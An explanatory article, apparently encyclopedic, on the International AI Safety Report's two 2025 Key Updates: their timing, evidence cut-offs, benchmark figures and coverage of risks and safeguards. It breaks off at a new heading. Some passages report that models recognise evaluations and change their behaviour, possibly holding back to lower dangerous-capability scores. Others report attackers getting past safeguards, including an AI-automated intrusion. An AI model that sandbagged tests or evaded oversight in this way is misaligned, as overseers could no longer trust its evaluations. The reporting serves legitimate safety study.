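# The Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report: interim assessments between annual editions

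## The International AI Safety Report and its publication dates

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many different kinds of task, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. These need not be artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that would match people at almost all cognitive work. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the report, and the UK government publishes it.

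Since May 2024, the series has included an interim report, two full editions about a year apart and, in the autumn between those editions, two much shorter publications called Key Updates. The First Key Update (October 2025) covered AI capabilities and their implications for risk. The Second Key Update (November 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both were prompted by concern that a yearly report goes out of date too quickly in a field where systems change within months. Whether they helped depends a good deal on when each publication came out and how recent its research was.

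### The mandate from Bletchley Park

In November 2023, the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI through an international report, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's web page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The European Union and the United Nations also backed the plan. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that periodically assesses climate research, as his inspiration.

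The interim report and the two full editions were each timed to come out shortly before a follow-up summit of governments. These summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Only the first full edition was late. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), the UK government's press release for the interim report, officials expected the final version by the end of 2024, but it appeared at the end of January 2025, still in time for the Paris summit. The two Key Updates came out between the Paris and New Delhi summits, and neither was timed to a summit.

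The Report synthesises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), leaves it to policymakers to balance the opportunities and risks of AI and to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. Because the field moves quickly, it also cites work that has not been peer reviewed. Its criteria for sources include describing methods clearly, engaging with the earlier literature and discussing objections in good faith.

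The report's scope has narrowed. The first full edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as weapons and loss of control. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) focused on what they call emerging risks, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left most of the broader social questions to other assessments.

### Who makes the Report

The Chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for each publication and oversees its development throughout. The writers, who work mostly at universities and research institutes, have full discretion over the content under the Chair's leadership. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers for that edition and for both Key Updates.

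Senior Advisers are leading researchers who advise the writers and comment on drafts. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who advise the Chair on content. Members give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy. The UK government's public notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes the principles and procedures they work under. For the first full edition, the Panel had nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries and the same three organisations. The difference is the United States, which is missing from the second list.

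The Secretariat, which administers the work, has staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the Secretariat temporarily, until the participating countries had used talks at the UN and elsewhere to help them choose a long-term international home, but the same two institutes still ran it a year later.

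The Report has editorial independence but no institution of its own to secure it. Bengio wrote in the interim report that the UK government's agreement to complete independence for the scientists had been important to him, and the government has stated that neither it nor industry influenced the content. But the Crown owns the copyright, and every volume appears in a UK ministry's research series.

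### Dates, lengths and intervals

The table lists the five publications in order. The last column gives each publication's evidence cut-off, the date after which the writers add no new research. Where no exact date is available, the column gives the earliest possible month, judging by the newest material in the text.

| Publication | Released | Days since the previous one | PDF pages | References | Evidence cut-off |
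|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | – | 132 | 861 | March 2024 or later |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | 257 | 298 | 1,366 | 5 December 2024 (end of writing) |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 | 32 | 168 | August 2025 or later |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 | 28 | 175 | October 2025 or later |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | 70 | 220 | 1,451 | "published before December 2025" |

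Several of the release dates come from outside the documents, whose covers give only a month. The UK government (2024) dates the interim report to 17 May. The exact days for the Key Updates come from two Australian government web pages that introduce the updates to Australian readers, *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). The release date for the second full edition is the date of its press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

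The full editions came out 370 days apart, within a week of a full year, but the updates between them were not evenly spaced. Nothing followed the January 2025 edition for 259 days, or 70% of the time between editions, and then two updates and the next full edition came out within 111 days. Even spacing would have put about 123 days between publications.

The two Key Updates together run to 60 pages, including reference lists, compared with 220 for the 2026 full edition and 298 for its predecessor. They list 343 references in total, a little under a quarter of the number in the 2026 edition. Although the 2026 edition is shorter than its predecessor, it lists 85 more references.

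No Key Update is known to have followed the 2026 edition as of early December 2026, ten months after the edition's release. When the Australian government revised its two pages on 1 June 2026, it still described the October and November publications as the first and second of two. If the series had repeated the previous year's 259-day gap between the annual edition and the first Key Update, a third Key Update would have appeared around 20 October 2026. The lack of a known third update is weak evidence that the format has lapsed, since one could have been missed or could still be coming.

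It is also unclear whether a third full edition is planned. On the earlier schedule it would not be due until February 2027, so its absence so far means little. The public commitments don't settle the question either. In January 2025 the UK government confirmed Bengio as Chair for that year only, and it tied its own role to the search for a permanent home for the report.

On 1 July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released a preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and its report is easy to mistake for a continuation of the International AI Safety Report. But the panel is a separate body with a much wider brief, which includes health, education, human rights and child safety. Bengio had explained in the foreword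 to the 2026 edition that the Report's narrower scope would help it complement the UN panel's work.

### What an evidence cut-off is

A new report describes the state of research at its evidence cut-off, though readers tend to assume it describes the present. The weeks between the cut-off and the release are spent on review, editing and production. If an important result appears in those weeks, the report is already out of date on that point when it comes out.

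This happened to the first full edition, which the writers finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) addressed the results in a two-page Chair's note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. He left the chapters unchanged and asked readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

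The publications define their cut-offs differently, which limits how precisely they can be compared. The date of 5 December 2024 marks the end of writing, but newer research could have been excluded before then. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the First Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), says only that the content of the previous volume was final in "late 2024". The 2026 edition uses the publication date of the evidence, with a cut-off of 30 November 2025.

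For the other three, the newest material in the text gives the earliest possible cut-off date. The interim report counts Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, among the most powerful models of its time. The First Key Update gives the best score "as of August 2025" on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 fields. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), cites an October 2025 paper on watermarks for AI-generated images. The true cut-offs may be some weeks later.

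The 2026 edition stopped taking in evidence five days after the Second Key Update came out. On safeguards and risk management, the edition could therefore draw on at most about two months of research that was too recent for the update.

### The evidence dilemma

Cut-offs matter because the series exists to ease what Bengio and his co-writers call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about AI's effects on society. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that fail or do harm, and those measures can become entrenched. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

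In May 2024 the interim report found no strong evidence that AI systems at the time could help malicious people make biological weapons. The few available studies did not clearly show that AI made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than an internet search did. During 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out, through their own tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help. Yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how far material barriers, rather than lack of knowledge, were holding such people back. An official who decided in May 2024 to wait for proof would still have been waiting in February 2026, with far more capable systems in public use.

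The UN panel has since made a similar point. In a press release quoted by Xinhua, it wrote that governments cannot regulate AI well without scientific evidence, but may have missed their chance by the time the science is settled. That statement covers only the risk of waiting, while the 2026 edition gives equal space to the risk of acting on a mistaken view, which fits a document that makes no policy recommendations.

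More frequent publication can ease only part of the dilemma. If a relevant study already exists, a Key Update can bring it to governments months before the next full edition would. But in the biological case, much of the difficulty was that the studies needed to settle the question did not yet exist.

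## What a Key Update is and what prompted it

In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio describes Key Updates as "shorter, focused reports that highlight the most important developments between full editions". He writes that one publication a year is not enough because AI can change significantly within months, and sometimes within weeks.

The foreword does not define the format further, but both Key Updates cover selected topics, report changes since a named full edition, and carry the Report's name and institutions.

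### What the two updates have in common

The January 2025 edition has a section on each of thirteen risks, from fake content to copyright infringement. The First Key Update has five sections on risk. Four return to risks from the January list: biological weapons, cyberattacks, the labour market and loss of human control over AI. The fifth covers AI companions, which are systems designed for ongoing personal relationships with their users. They had no section of their own in January.

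Bengio writes that a topic was included if "especially significant changes" had occurred since January 2025, but he does not say how large a change had to be. This makes the omissions hard to interpret. For instance, the update has no section on privacy, perhaps because little had changed there or perhaps because the writers were already working to the narrower scope of the 2026 edition. The Second Key Update is more explicit. It describes four layers of defence against harm from AI but leaves one of them, societal resilience (society's ability to resist, recover from or adapt to harm), to the 2026 edition.

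Both Key Updates report changes since the January 2025 edition, so the Second does not use the First as its baseline. Near the front of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also list the key developments since January 2025. A Key Update therefore supplements one full edition without becoming the baseline for the next, which covers the same months again.

The First Key Update uses two different starting dates. In the foreword, Bengio counts from January 2025, when the full edition came out. The chapter on risks starts from late 2024, when the writers finished that edition. OpenAI's o3 results fall between the two dates, so the later one would exclude them.

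The Report's name and institutions matter because they determine on whose behalf a claim is made. Both updates carry the Report's title and have the same Chair and Secretariat, along with an Expert Advisory Panel and Senior Advisers. The First Key Update also repeats the January 2025 edition's disclaimer word for word.

On the day the update was released, the Chair and the two lead writers also presented its findings in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an opinion article for Transformer, an online publication about AI. The article goes further than the update, concluding that AI capabilities are more likely to keep improving than to plateau, and that policymakers and others may need to "brace for impact". The three researchers published this as their own opinion, whereas a Key Update comes from a project with nominees from 30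 countries on its advisory panel.

### Similar publications that are not Key Updates

The interim report of May 2024 is the easiest to confuse with a Key Update. The German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), whose chief executive is Germany's nominee on the Panel, mixes up the two terms in its website notice *First key update to the AI Safety Report*, which calls the October 2025 update the team's "first interim report".

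The interim report covered the whole subject, from capabilities through risks to technical remedies, and no edition came before it. The Logic, a news outlet, reported in May 2024 that Bengio hoped the next edition would cover more of the scientific literature and include submissions from companies and civil society. The January 2025 edition replaced the interim report, building on its text and adding topics such as open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The interim report was in effect a first draft, whereas a Key Update does not replace the full edition it belongs to.

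The Chair's note on o3 in the January 2025 edition comes closer to a Key Update. It covers a single development and has a precise starting point, when the writing of that edition ended. However, it was published in the edition it updates rather than between editions, and Bengio wrote it partly in the first person.

In the note, Bengio explained that o3's results pointed to the value of inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power to work on a given problem. This makes models more expensive to use, but he added that R1, a model DeepSeek released that January, showed that researchers were bringing the cost down. Nine months later, inference scaling was one of the main subjects of the First Key Update.

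The Extended Summary for Policymakers, published in February 2026, shortens the 2026 edition for readers with less time. Like a Key Update, it is selective, but it draws on the edition itself rather than on later research. The 2026 edition's list of key developments is also selective and covers changes since an earlier edition, but it is a page within a full edition.

A Key Update also differs from a correction, which fixes a statement that was wrong when published. An update does not have to retract anything in the earlier edition. For example, newer models soon beat the test scores in the January 2025 edition, but that did not make those scores errors.

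The UK government's public change logs list no corrections to the early volumes. The only logged changes are translations of the executive summary, added to the web page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and a link to the Report's new website, added to the page for the interim report by Bengio. Any later corrections would probably have appeared on that website instead.

One coding score in the First Key Update was already out of date on the day it came out. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a press release from Bengio's office, raises the score from over 60% to over 70% in a bracketed remark, because models had improved since the writers finalised the text. Like the Chair's note, this was a late addition, but it was made to the press release, not the document.

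### The official reason

In Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl make the same argument from speed as the foreword, but they also argue that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. When the first full edition came out, reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain. By October 2025, millions of people used them every day and thought nothing of it. If people do lose track of progress this way, an update is useful even to an official who follows the news closely, because it adds up many small advances that each seemed minor at the time.

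Reasoning models are the main development the Key Updates describe. Earlier models answered immediately by predicting the most likely continuation of a text. To build a reasoning model, developers follow the initial training with a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives positive feedback for correct solutions. The resulting model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on complex questions when it has more computing power for those steps.

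According to Bengio and colleagues, all major general-purpose models now go through such training, and the gains have been most striking in fields like mathematics, where answers are easy to check. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, so anyone judging progress only by the size of new models would have missed much of it.

The Key Updates also point to AI systems that work on their own for longer. Researchers measure this by giving AI systems tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a person would need, and finding the length at which the systems succeed half the time. One study of software engineering and related research tasks found that this length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025.

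The third main item is the precautionary safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added to new models. The article also covers AI systems' improved ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and models that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to publish several times a year on capabilities than on the labour market. Test scores can change within weeks of a new model's release, while evidence on wages or employment may take much longer to appear. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledge that effects on society are slower to appear and harder to measure, partly because people need time to work AI into their jobs.

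### Event or calendar

The speed of AI development explains why the Report might need updates, but not why the First Key Update came out in October 2025 rather than, say, June. Two kinds of trigger could have set the date. With an event trigger, the writers publish when something specific happens, such as a model passing a set score on a test of dangerous knowledge. With a calendar trigger, they publish at a planned time and report whatever has changed by then.

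Neither Bengio nor his co-writers name a particular event that led them to act, and no published threshold for issuing an update has been found. Some of the wording still suggests that events trigger the updates. Bengio's test is "especially significant changes", and the introduction to the Transformer article refers to developments that "necessitated an early update".

The dates do not fit well with a single event prompting the update either. The o3 results came in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so if the arrival of reasoning models had been the trigger, an update could have followed in the spring. In July 2025, several general-purpose models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That is closer to October, but the First Key Update treats it as one advance among many. Perhaps the writers judged at some point that enough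 had changed. That would be reasonable, but outsiders cannot check it without a stated threshold.

AI companies publish thresholds of this kind, and their experience suggests that an event trigger would be hard to operate. Anthropic requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 once a model crosses certain capability thresholds. The First Key Update reports that the company applied these protections to Claude 4 Opus when it had not established that the model had crossed the thresholds, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had. A similar rule for the Report would require someone to decide, on equally incomplete evidence, whether it was time to publish.

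The calendar explanation has more support. In the October press release, Bengio calls the First Key Update a "bridge" to the full edition due before the AI Impact Summit in India. His November statement in PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) likewise describes the updates as coming "in advance of" that edition. Both updates were published during the wait for the full edition, and only that edition was timed for a summit.

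The division of subjects also looks planned, because the two updates together cover all three parts of the January 2025 edition (capabilities, risks and risk management). Bengio explained in November that it was essential to cover risk management as well as follow capabilities and risks. His reason was to complete the coverage, not to respond to something that had happened since October. The title "First Key Update" and the plural "Key Updates" in its foreword indicate that Bengio expected more than one from the start.

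However, the updates followed the calendar only loosely, with no known advance schedule and very uneven intervals. There has apparently been no third Key Update, which suggests that the updates did not become a yearly routine. Its absence is also hard to explain if significant events triggered the updates, unless nothing since the 2026 edition counted as especially significant. Most likely, general concern about the pace of AI led the Chair and his colleagues to create the format, and the production of the 2026 edition largely determined when they used it.

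### When the updates were planned

The earliest known public mentions of Key Updates date from 15 October 2025, when the First Key Update was published. That day's press release says Key Updates "have been introduced", but not when or by whom.

Earlier official statements about the Report's future do not mention Key Updates. In the UK government's press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, officials gave plans only for the Report's Secretariat and Chair. In his foreword to the edition released that day, Bengio referred to "future publications", a phrase too general to show whether he meant Key Updates.

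On 4 July 2025 the government revised its public notice about the panel that advises Bengio. According to the revised notice, "the second publication" would build on the first, which suggests that nothing was due in between. This is weak evidence, because the change log for that day records only a new list of panel members, so the sentence may predate the revision. According to a notice on the withdrawn web page for the 2025 edition, "updates and future reports" will appear on the Report's own site, but "updates" may just mean news.

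A note in the 2026 edition on two advisers to the Chair, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, gives a planning phase of February to July 2025. Both Key Updates list the two men in the writing group as "Interim Lead 2026", so people who helped plan the full edition also worked on the updates. The team may well have decided on the format during the planning phase, though Bengio and colleagues do not say so. They must have decided some time before the First Key Update's release in October, since the writers had to draft it and put it through review. The decision most likely came between February and September 2025.

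## What the two updates reported and what the 2026 edition kept

The First Key Update consists mostly of short judgements, some supported by test scores. Several of the most striking figures from October 2025 appear only in the Transformer article, which Bengio and colleagues published as their own opinion.

All the scores in this section are from 2025. Newer models have scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

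### Six measurements and their starting points

The table lists six results from the October update and article. The earlier figures are for the start of 2025, except that the figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, is for December 2024. The last column shows what happened to each result in the 2026 edition.

| Measurement | Earlier figure | October 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
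| Humanity's Last Exam, correct answers | about 5% | about 25% | Not in the capabilities chapter |
| FrontierMath, correct answers | about 10% | about 25% | Repeated, with an earlier starting point |
| GPQA Diamond, correct answers | about 75% | about 85% | Repeated as "over 80%" |
| Length of software task done with 50% reliability | about 40 minutes | over two hours | Repeated, but the opening list uses a stricter threshold |
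| Real software vulnerabilities reproduced in one attempt | under 10% | almost 30% | Chart of what is probably the same test, no figure in the text |
| Simulated customer service tasks completed | none given | under 40% | Not in the capabilities chapter |

It is unclear when AI models scored about 5% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 2,500 questions. The First Key Update reports a score of less than 5% for models released in early 2024 and 26% for the best models in August 2025. In Transformer, Bengio and colleagues, who also wrote the update, date the figure of about 5% to the beginning of 2025. The two dates are nearly a year apart, so it is uncertain how much of the fivefold rise took place in 2025. The January 2025 edition could not have provided a baseline, because its writers finished before the exam came out.

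About 30% of the exam's official chemistry and biology answers are also likely wrong, according to the title of an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse. Bengio and colleagues cite the analysis as a source on the shortcomings of AI tests, but the update's text does not mention the figure.

FrontierMath's problems are original, and the mathematicians behind it keep them unpublished so that models cannot access them in advance. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, about half require graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research questions that take top mathematicians hours or days. In Transformer, Bengio and colleagues had said that all the problems take experts hours or days. If the later description is right, a model could score 25% without solving any problem that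 hard, although recent models have had some success even with the hardest ones.

The article and the edition both give about 25% as the latest FrontierMath score, but they measure the improvement from different starting points. The edition starts from the benchmark's release in 2024, when the best systems scored under 2%, which makes the improvement look much larger. It attributes the 25% to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. So although the edition has a later evidence cut-off, its text gives no newer score than the October article. Its chart of test results does run to November.

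GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A rise from 75% to 85% means that wrong answers fell by two-fifths, from 25% to 15%, though the gain looks modest beside the others. The First Key Update says only that models had improved on this test. The 2026 edition's "over 80%" is consistent with October's 85% because it is a lower bound.

For coding, Bengio and colleagues relied mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a database of small and medium-sized problems from real software projects. The best systems solved almost none of these at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% in 2025. Some of the improvement may come from memorisation. Researchers found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' text and the benchmark's problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which its creators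 designed to limit memorisation, the top reasoning model solved 53% of the medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones without external tools.

Bengio and colleagues kept SWE-bench Verified in the 2026 edition's chart and gave more attention to the general problem of models training on test questions. They point out that most developers neither track nor disclose whether theirs have.

The customer service result shows how much lower scores can be on realistic work, but there is no earlier score to compare it with, so it cannot show whether AI was improving. The researchers simulated a company's customer service, and experts in the field judged the simulation realistic in 90% of cases. Bengio and colleagues report similarly weak results elsewhere, with the best agents completing 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and the best model succeeding at 12% of open-ended web tasks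 such as planning a trip.

The 2026 edition's chapter on capabilities omits these three figures but keeps the conclusion that AI systems tend to do better in controlled tests than in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". One of their examples is an agent that fails a whole task because a pop-up advertisement appears on a website.

### Two hours or half an hour

In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could do some coding tasks that would take a person over two hours. In February, they wrote in the list of key developments at the front of the 2026 edition that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. The lower figure does not mean that AI had become less capable or that the October figure was wrong.

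Both figures are based on the same research by Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They created 170 tasks in software engineering and research, ranging from bug fixes that take a person minutes to new features that take days. AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, so the length of task they can do depends on the success rate required.

| Success rate | Task length in 2025 | Task length a year earlier |
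|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25 to 30 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| 50% | just over two hours | 18 minutes |
| under 25% | four hours | not given |

The October figure and the one in the February list can both be true of the same system at the same time, because the first uses a success rate of 50% and the second uses 80%. The best systems would complete about five of ten tasks that each take a person about two hours, and about eight of ten tasks that each take half an hour.

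In its section on current capabilities, the 2026 edition gives both results in a single sentence, reporting 50% success on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. But that section starts sixteen pages after the list of key developments, where the only hint of a threshold is the word "reliably". The First Key Update has a similar weakness, since its introduction mentions tasks that take humans hours but the 50% figure appears only in the next chapter.

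The starting figures also differ, but they are for different dates. Bengio and colleagues give 18 minutes for a year earlier in the update and 40 minutes for January 2025 in the article, both at the 50% threshold. The two figures imply the same pace, with task length doubling every four to five months.

This is faster than the trend in the 2026 edition, which uses the average since 2019, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, going from half-hour tasks to four-hour tasks would take about 21 months, compared with about 13 at the 2025 pace. One year is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, but an official planning ahead would want to know that the edition's projections are based on the slower pace.

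Bengio and colleagues say that even the stricter threshold, 80% success, is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings, so the word "reliably" overstates performance at that level. They add that the tasks leave out much of the messiness of real software work, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others.

### Judgements on risk

The judgement on biological weapons became firmer between October and February. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could soon help users develop such weapons, but that the evidence was limited and contested. They cited a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, on which current language models outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. The 2026 edition repeats this result, names the model as o3, and states that AI systems can already provide information relevant to weapons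 development.

The edition also includes an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Laws and safety concerns restrict such research on real weapons, so researchers use harmless substitute tasks. In this study, AI systems without safeguards helped participants substantially. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, though they had few participants and tested weaker models.

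The new study seems to come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4, because Bengio and colleagues give the same reference for both. The First Key Update also cites that documentation. If the study does come from there, the evidence was already available in October, so part of the change between October and February was in what the writers chose to report.

The central judgement on cyberattacks remained that AI helps both attackers and defenders, and that it is unclear which side will gain more. In October, Bengio and colleagues cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027. They also reported that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a complete attack without human guidance.

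Bengio and colleagues keep that limit in the 2026 edition but add a case that comes close to it. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. The case was new, since it became public after the First Key Update.

One cyber figure changed meaning between the two publications. DARPA, a US defence research agency, held a competition in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. In October, Bengio and colleagues reported that one system had found 77% of these "synthetic" vulnerabilities and patched 61%. In the 2026 edition's executive summary, they write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software", which sounds like a share of all flaws in ordinary programs, a total nobody knows.

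The body of the edition's cyberattacks section gives the accurate version, but the box at the start of the section repeats the mistake and adds that the result placed the agent in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. That ranking appears nowhere else in the section and may belong to a different competition.

The vulnerability result in the table of six measurements comes from another test, which measures whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software in one attempt. Bengio and colleagues defined success as producing a working exploit, which an attacker could use. The matching test in the 2026 edition is probably CyberGym, which Bengio and colleagues describe more modestly as producing an input that triggers a known vulnerability. Triggering a flaw can fall well short of breaking into a system, so the rise to almost 30% may overstate how useful the models were to attackers.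 The article also reports that 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities were found with GPT-5, up from seven with GPT-4.1, but the edition's section on cyberattacks omits this.

The findings on labour changed little. In October, Bengio and colleagues found that many workers had adopted AI but that overall employment and wages had hardly changed. They mentioned one study that suggested employment was falling among young workers in jobs that use AI intensively. In February, they again found no effect on overall employment, citing research from Denmark and the United States. By then, several studies suggested that employment had declined among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations.

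The 2026 edition dropped some of the context for a smaller finding, on programmers' productivity. One Key Update cited an experiment in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools, and noted that it had only 16 participants, who already knew their large codebases well. The 2026 edition's chapter on capabilities repeats the 19% without the number of participants, though it adds that the developers believed AI was making them faster.

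The First Key Update had a separate section on AI companions, but the 2026 edition covers them under risks to human autonomy. In October, Bengio and colleagues listed possible benefits, such as less loneliness and depression, and suggested harms ranging from emotional dependence to reported cases of self-harm, but did not estimate how common the harms were. In the 2026 edition's executive summary, they write that a small share of users show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. Companions have tens of millions of users, so even a small share could be many people, but the pattern alone does not show that companions cause the loneliness.

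The largest shift concerns models that recognise tests. In October, Bengio and colleagues described a small number of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models detected an evaluation and changed their behaviour. By February, they wrote that models regularly identify test prompts as tests, drawing on both experiments by outside evaluators and developers' own pre-release checks.

This finding casts more doubt on low scores for dangerous knowledge than on high scores in mathematics, because a model that detects a test can lower its score by holding back but cannot raise it that way. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control.

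### Safeguards in the Second Key Update

The Second Key Update describes what developers and governments were doing about these risks. Its main idea is defence-in-depth, using several safeguards so that one may work when another fails. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or remove dangerous material from its training data. When they build the model into a product, they can add filters and monitors. After release, tools such as watermarks help investigators trace AI-generated content.

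Bengio and colleagues argue that several flawed safeguards used together can protect much better than any one of them alone. But they cite research in which attackers got through several layers by designing an attack for each. Layers protect best when they fail independently, and a skilled attacker can make them fail together. The 2026 edition's executive summary still recommends layering safeguards, in the same general terms.

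Persistent attackers could still easily get past individual safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimate that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. The estimate uses results that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate had been falling slightly. As with the length of software tasks, the result depends on the chosen threshold. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts would mean about a 7% chance per attempt.

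In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that attacks have become more difficult but still sometimes work. They give no success rate there, so it is hard to tell whether anything had improved since November.

The Second Key Update also counts at least 12 companies with Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how a company will test its most capable models and what protections it will add if they become dangerous. It names all 12, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and reports that the number more than doubled in 2025.

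The 2026 edition keeps the number 12 but uses it for the companies that "published or updated" a framework in 2025. Some of those frameworks were revisions, but a hurried reader could take all 12 to be new.

Having a framework is weak evidence of how well a company will follow it. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the measures are voluntary and that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing their models against theft. The frameworks also lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. In February, Bengio and colleagues still described risk management as largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

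Bengio and colleagues estimated in November that open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed models, and that the gap had narrowed. A capability that companies guard in a closed model may therefore be available for anyone to download within a year. One of the estimate's two sources dates from 2024, so the estimate is less current than its publication date suggests. The executive summary of the 2026 edition omits the size of the gap and focuses on how developers cannot recall an open-weight model and how users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

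Neither publication establishes how much harm these measures prevent. Bengio and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of shared ways to measure how safeguards perform in real use. They cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Bengio and colleagues remain doubtful in the 2026 edition, where they write that safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations.

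### What the updates left out

The clearest omission is societal resilience, the layer of defence left to the 2026 edition. That edition discusses measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. Bengio and colleagues expect other safeguards to fail in some cases, so these measures are needed. Governments, the Report's main audience, are largely responsible for such measures but had to wait until February for that part.

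The First Key Update has no sections on several risks that have their own in the 2026 edition, including manipulation, unreliable AI agents and AI-generated content used for crime. The lack of a section on manipulation is the oddest, because Bengio and colleagues write in the update's introduction that AI systems are getting better at influencing people's beliefs and decisions.

The October and November updates review the previous year, with only a few remarks about what might come next and no scenarios for the future. The 2026 edition presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people in cognitive work.

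In the foreword, the writers give "especially significant changes" as the reason for their selection. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues add that they chose risks where "substantial new evidence" called for a new assessment. The October press release from PR Newswire uses the phrase "critical developments".

These criteria sometimes select different topics. The labour section, for example, reports that employment and wages had barely changed, so it fits the criterion of new evidence much better than that of significant change. The evidence criterion might also have justified a section on manipulation, given the laboratory studies mentioned in the introduction.

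## Who wrote and reviewed the Key Updates

A small group of people chose the topics of the Key Updates and wrote the text, but the publicity credits a very large group. In the October press release on PR Newswire, Bengio's office calls the Report "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations", but later claims only the backing of a panel nominated by those countries and organisations, which is a weaker claim. In Transformer, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the First Key Update kept the Report's "high standards, expert input, and backing", and said the backing came from 30 countries and three international organisations. Officials who don't have time to check an update have to rely on such claims.

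### Four meanings of backing

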